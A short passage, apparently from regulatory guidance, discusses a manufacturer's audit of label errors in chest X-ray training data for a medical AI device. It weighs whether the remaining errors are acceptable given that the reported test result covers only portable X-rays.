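2. **Known errors:** The audit found that 15% of positive and 2% of negative labels were wrong, with more missed findings on portable X-rays.
3. **Correction:** Radiologists rechecked 37,000 images. An estimated 540 errors remain, and finding each of them would take about two hours.
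4. **Effect on the device:** The retrained model met the threshold that the manufacturer had set in advance, using test labels that did not come from the reports.
5. **Next check:** The manufacturer will repeat the audit if it adds new hospitals or X-ray machines, or if the definition of the finding changes.

A strict assessor could object that another 1,050 hours of reading is possible, and that "to the best extent possible" makes no allowance for cost. The manufacturer could reply that the remaining errors are rare and that the device passed an independent test despite them. But the reported test result is for portable X-rays, and all the remaining errors are in the other images. Before relying on this reply, the manufacturer should also set a threshold for those images and report their result separately.
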